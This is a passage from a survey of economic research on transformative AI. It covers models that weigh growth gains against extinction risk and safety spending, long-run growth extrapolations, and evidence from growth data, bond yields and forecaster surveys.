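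In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 or 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". Society chooses how long to use the AI and, if people survive, they keep the higher income permanently.

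Society should stop using the AI when the yearly existential risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to yearly consumption, equals the growth rate. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times yearly consumption per person. If the risk is 2 per cent, a year of using the AI brings an expected loss worth 2 × 6 = 12 per cent of consumption but only 10 per cent growth, so society should never start. If the risk is 1 per cent, the loss is 6 per cent, and society should keep using the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

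How long people should use the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the chance of extinction has reached 4 per cent.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when society adopts AI, and AI may also improve health. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

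| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer life does not lose its value in the same way. Avoiding death from cancer is the same kind of benefit as avoiding death from AI, so people might accept a fairly large risk of dying from AI to reduce their risk of dying from cancer.

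If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as people stop discounting the future, since they are risking an enormous future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90 per cent, partly because longer lives mean more people alive at once. Jones gives a simpler example of a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year. Halving the death rate doubles its population, so a nearly 50 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable.

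Those results compare having AI now with never having it. People who did not discount the future would wait a century for the same medicine if waiting made AI much safer. Jones acknowledges that delay or safety spending might change the answer, but leaves both out of the model.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per head. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

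In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a 0.3 per cent risk of death, although Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

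The best amount to spend on safety is zero in a third of the simulations, either because the risk is very small, for example 0.1 per cent, or because the spending achieves little. Jones has no data on how well such spending works, so the 8.1 per cent is an average over guesses. It is still striking, because it is calculated without placing any value on future generations. If future people together count twice as much as everyone alive today, the main estimate rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

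Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios from extinction to abundance and also find support for heavy spending on AI safety. In some of their cases, people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Later that year, in *The Paradox of Doom*, they made a less encouraging argument: the more likely people think extinction is, the less future they expect, and the less reason they see to invest in protecting it. This would work against the Kuznets curve just when the danger is greatest.

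### Why the advice differs

Jones's results suggest caution about AI unless it lengthens lives, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's favour speed. One reason is that refusing AI carries no risk in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the world is already dangerous, so stagnation is risky too. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they make this their main criticism of earlier work.

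Jones asks how far people should go with a dangerous technology, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask how fast people should pass through technologies they will eventually develop. The answers are compatible. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones's models have ζ = 1, so the speed of progress up to the stopping point does not affect the total risk. Both approaches also imply that people should spend more on safety as they get richer.

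How the models treat future generations matters more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge each path by whether humanity survives permanently, so higher consumption and longer lives have no value in themselves. Jones weighs these benefits against the risk of extinction. He discounts the future in his 2023 paper and leaves future people out of the main case in his 2025 paper.

With γ = 2, an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent, halves the death rate and has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes Jones's test, which allows an extinction risk of up to 29 per cent. If only humanity's survival counts, the AI is acceptable only if it reduces extinction risk from other sources by more than it adds. At 0.1 per cent a year, those sources would take about 220 years to add up to a 20 per cent chance of extinction.

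## What historical and market data show

The history of world output offers evidence about future growth that does not depend on assumptions about what machines can do. Growth has sped up markedly at least twice, with the adoption of farming and with industrialization, and some researchers have used this record to ask whether it could speed up again.

### Growth modes since prehistory

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. (The 2020 agenda cites a later version.) He found that three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, describe the series reasonably well. All three exist from the start, but the faster ones are at first too small to notice. Suppose one part of the economy doubles every hundred thousand years, and another starts at a millionth of its size but doubles every thousand.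 The small part overtakes the large one after about 20,000 years. Hanson projected that in the next mode, output would double in a matter of days.

The projection rests on only two transitions, and the early figures are weak. For the period from 1 million to 500,000 BCE, Hanson used a 1984 paper's estimate of half a million people. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later found that the paper's own land area and population density give 9.65 million.

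### One rule for all of history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with a single rule, that the world economy grows faster as it gets larger. Apart from random shocks and a small constant, the rule is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, growth speeds up until output becomes infinite at a finite date. From data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. The random shocks allow him to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In half of those that start from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 (with a standard error of eight years), and the chance that it never does is negligible.

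Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he doesn't expect infinite output. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up to the model, output surges and then falls to zero.

Much of the early data is guesswork. For dates before 1500 without income estimates, Roodman mostly assumes that income per head rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income dropping slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. He gives each figure a margin of error, from 100 per cent in 10,000 BCE to 1 per cent in 2000. Shifting the whole series down or up by these margins moves the median date only to 2050 or 2043, respectively.

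The recent data are a bigger problem for the model, because output since 1960 has fallen further and further behind its predictions. With data up to 2000, the median date for the explosion is 2031, and with data up to 2019 it is 2047, so the predicted explosion came only three years closer in 19 years. When Roodman fits the rule to population instead of output, the date is 2175. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar rule to population and got Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

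### Why growth stopped speeding up

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers a plausible explanation for the misfit. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop. Since about 1900, output per head in the most advanced economies has grown steadily. AI could restore the loop if it can do what extra people used to do in both production and research. On this account, the historical record shows that such a loop can speed up growth, but it can't be used to predict when this would happen, because that depends on when AI becomes good enough.

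Davidson uses a threshold of 30 per cent for explosive growth, roughly ten times today's rate. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03 per cent in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. If the gaps between these dates had kept shrinking in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30 per cent in the 1940s.

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was more confident. In a draft report from the same period, she estimated about an 80 per cent chance that AI would raise world growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year by 2100, and about a 50 per cent chance that it would do so by 2050.

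Some economists doubt that growth is exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity rises by one point a year, its growth rate is 2 per cent when it is at 50 and 1 per cent when it is at 100. But *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Even a century of steady growth would therefore be weak evidence against another such change.

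### Signs of a take-off

Nordhaus (2015; journal version 2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model in which growth accelerates without limit, worked out what should happen beforehand, and checked whether it was happening. For example, productivity growth should speed up, and the share of income going to owners of capital should approach 100 per cent. He concluded that a singularity was not near. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus means not before 2100, and productivity growth was slowing. A commenter on the post counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a century away.

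US growth has been faster lately, though quarterly figures vary widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown 2026) reports that the government raised its estimate of the annual rate from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, partly because of investment in AI. The rate was 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9 per cent for the current quarter.

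Productivity figures are just as sensitive to the period. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which appeared before the government revised output upwards. Over the whole year, it rose by an ordinary 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

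Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that workers' share of income was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000, so the decline began long before today's AI systems. If it continued at the same average pace, the labour share would reach zero in about 125 years.

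These numbers neither confirm nor refute a prediction about what happens once machines can do every task. People still do many tasks, and if those are bottlenecks, growth could stay near its old rate until quite late in the process of automation. The recent acceleration also doesn't show that AI is replacing workers, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

Korinek and colleagues make a similar point about the labour market, where AI has so far had fairly muted effects. Those effects could stay small, or they could be the start of a much larger change. Their three scenarios for 2030 hardly diverge before 2028. Data can still test a prediction that specifies a date. For example, growth of 15 per cent in 2030, as in their extreme scenario, would stand out from quarterly noise.

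### Share prices

Asset prices might give an earlier signal, because they depend on what investors expect. In the GPI working paper *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) measures how far the shares of major US AI companies become volatile together. She separates shocks that affect only this industry from shocks that affect the whole economy. The AI shocks in her sample coincide with acquisitions, product launches, new versions and announcements about regulation.

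"Risk" here means financial volatility and is not directly related to extinction. The method shows that investors consider AI news important for AI companies, but such news need not affect economic growth. For example, an AI company's shares can rise because investors expect it to take customers from its rivals.

### Interest rates

Bonds are more informative, since a government bond pays the same amount whichever companies succeed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use them to ask whether investors expect transformative AI. Mazlish gave his affiliation as Oxford and GPI. In the standard theory, leaving out uncertainty,

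real interest rate = impatience + hazard rate + γ × expected growth

where γ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders therefore demand a higher rate in either case. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent adds 16 percentage points.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. They later added evidence that medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher where growth is higher. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

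Low interest rates are much better evidence against a confident expectation of transformative AI than against a modest probability of it. Suppose investors see a 20 per cent chance that, within 30 years, people either go extinct or become so rich that money hardly matters. A bond that pays out in 30 years would be worthless to them in either case, so they would pay 20 per cent less for it. That would raise its annual yield by only about 0.7 percentage points, which many other influences on yields could hide.

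The theory also treats growth as simply more consumption. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates could fall. By contrast, in the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, so interest rates rise substantially before the AI exists.

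*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields change when investors learn something new about AI. The 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall occurred mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

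The simple theory predicts the opposite if AI news makes people expect faster growth. At face value, the result implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. That seems implausible, because investors would have had to see impressive new models and conclude that AI was less likely to change the world.

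Yields could also fall because AI moves income towards wealthy people, who save a lot and want safe assets. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also argue that falling yields need not mean investors expect slower growth. In work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released open ones, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

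Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The study is good evidence that investors think AI matters well beyond the technology industry, but it is unclear even whether AI raised or lowered their growth expectations.

### Recent forecasts

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell and Halperin, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2 per cent.

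In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario. In this scenario, by 2030 AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

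These forecasts are far below explosive growth, but they don't show that economists rule it out, because an 80 per cent range leaves out the top tenth of the possibilities. Davidson made the same complaint about an older survey, in which experts expected growth to average about 2 per cent a year until 2100. Those experts weren't shown the long-run acceleration in growth or asked about explosive growth. Karger and colleagues at least had respondents consider very capable AI in their rapid scenario.

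The public may expect larger effects in the near term. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do various cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. They put the median answers into their model, which gave a GDP 8 per cent higher in 2030 than without AI. The respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, so the figure also depends on the model. In Korinek and colleagues' own scenarios, AI raises GDP by 1.6 to 32 per cent by 2030, but they do not say how likely each scenario is.

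In Karger and colleagues' survey, experts disagreed much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Their growth forecasts may therefore not converge much as AI systems improve.
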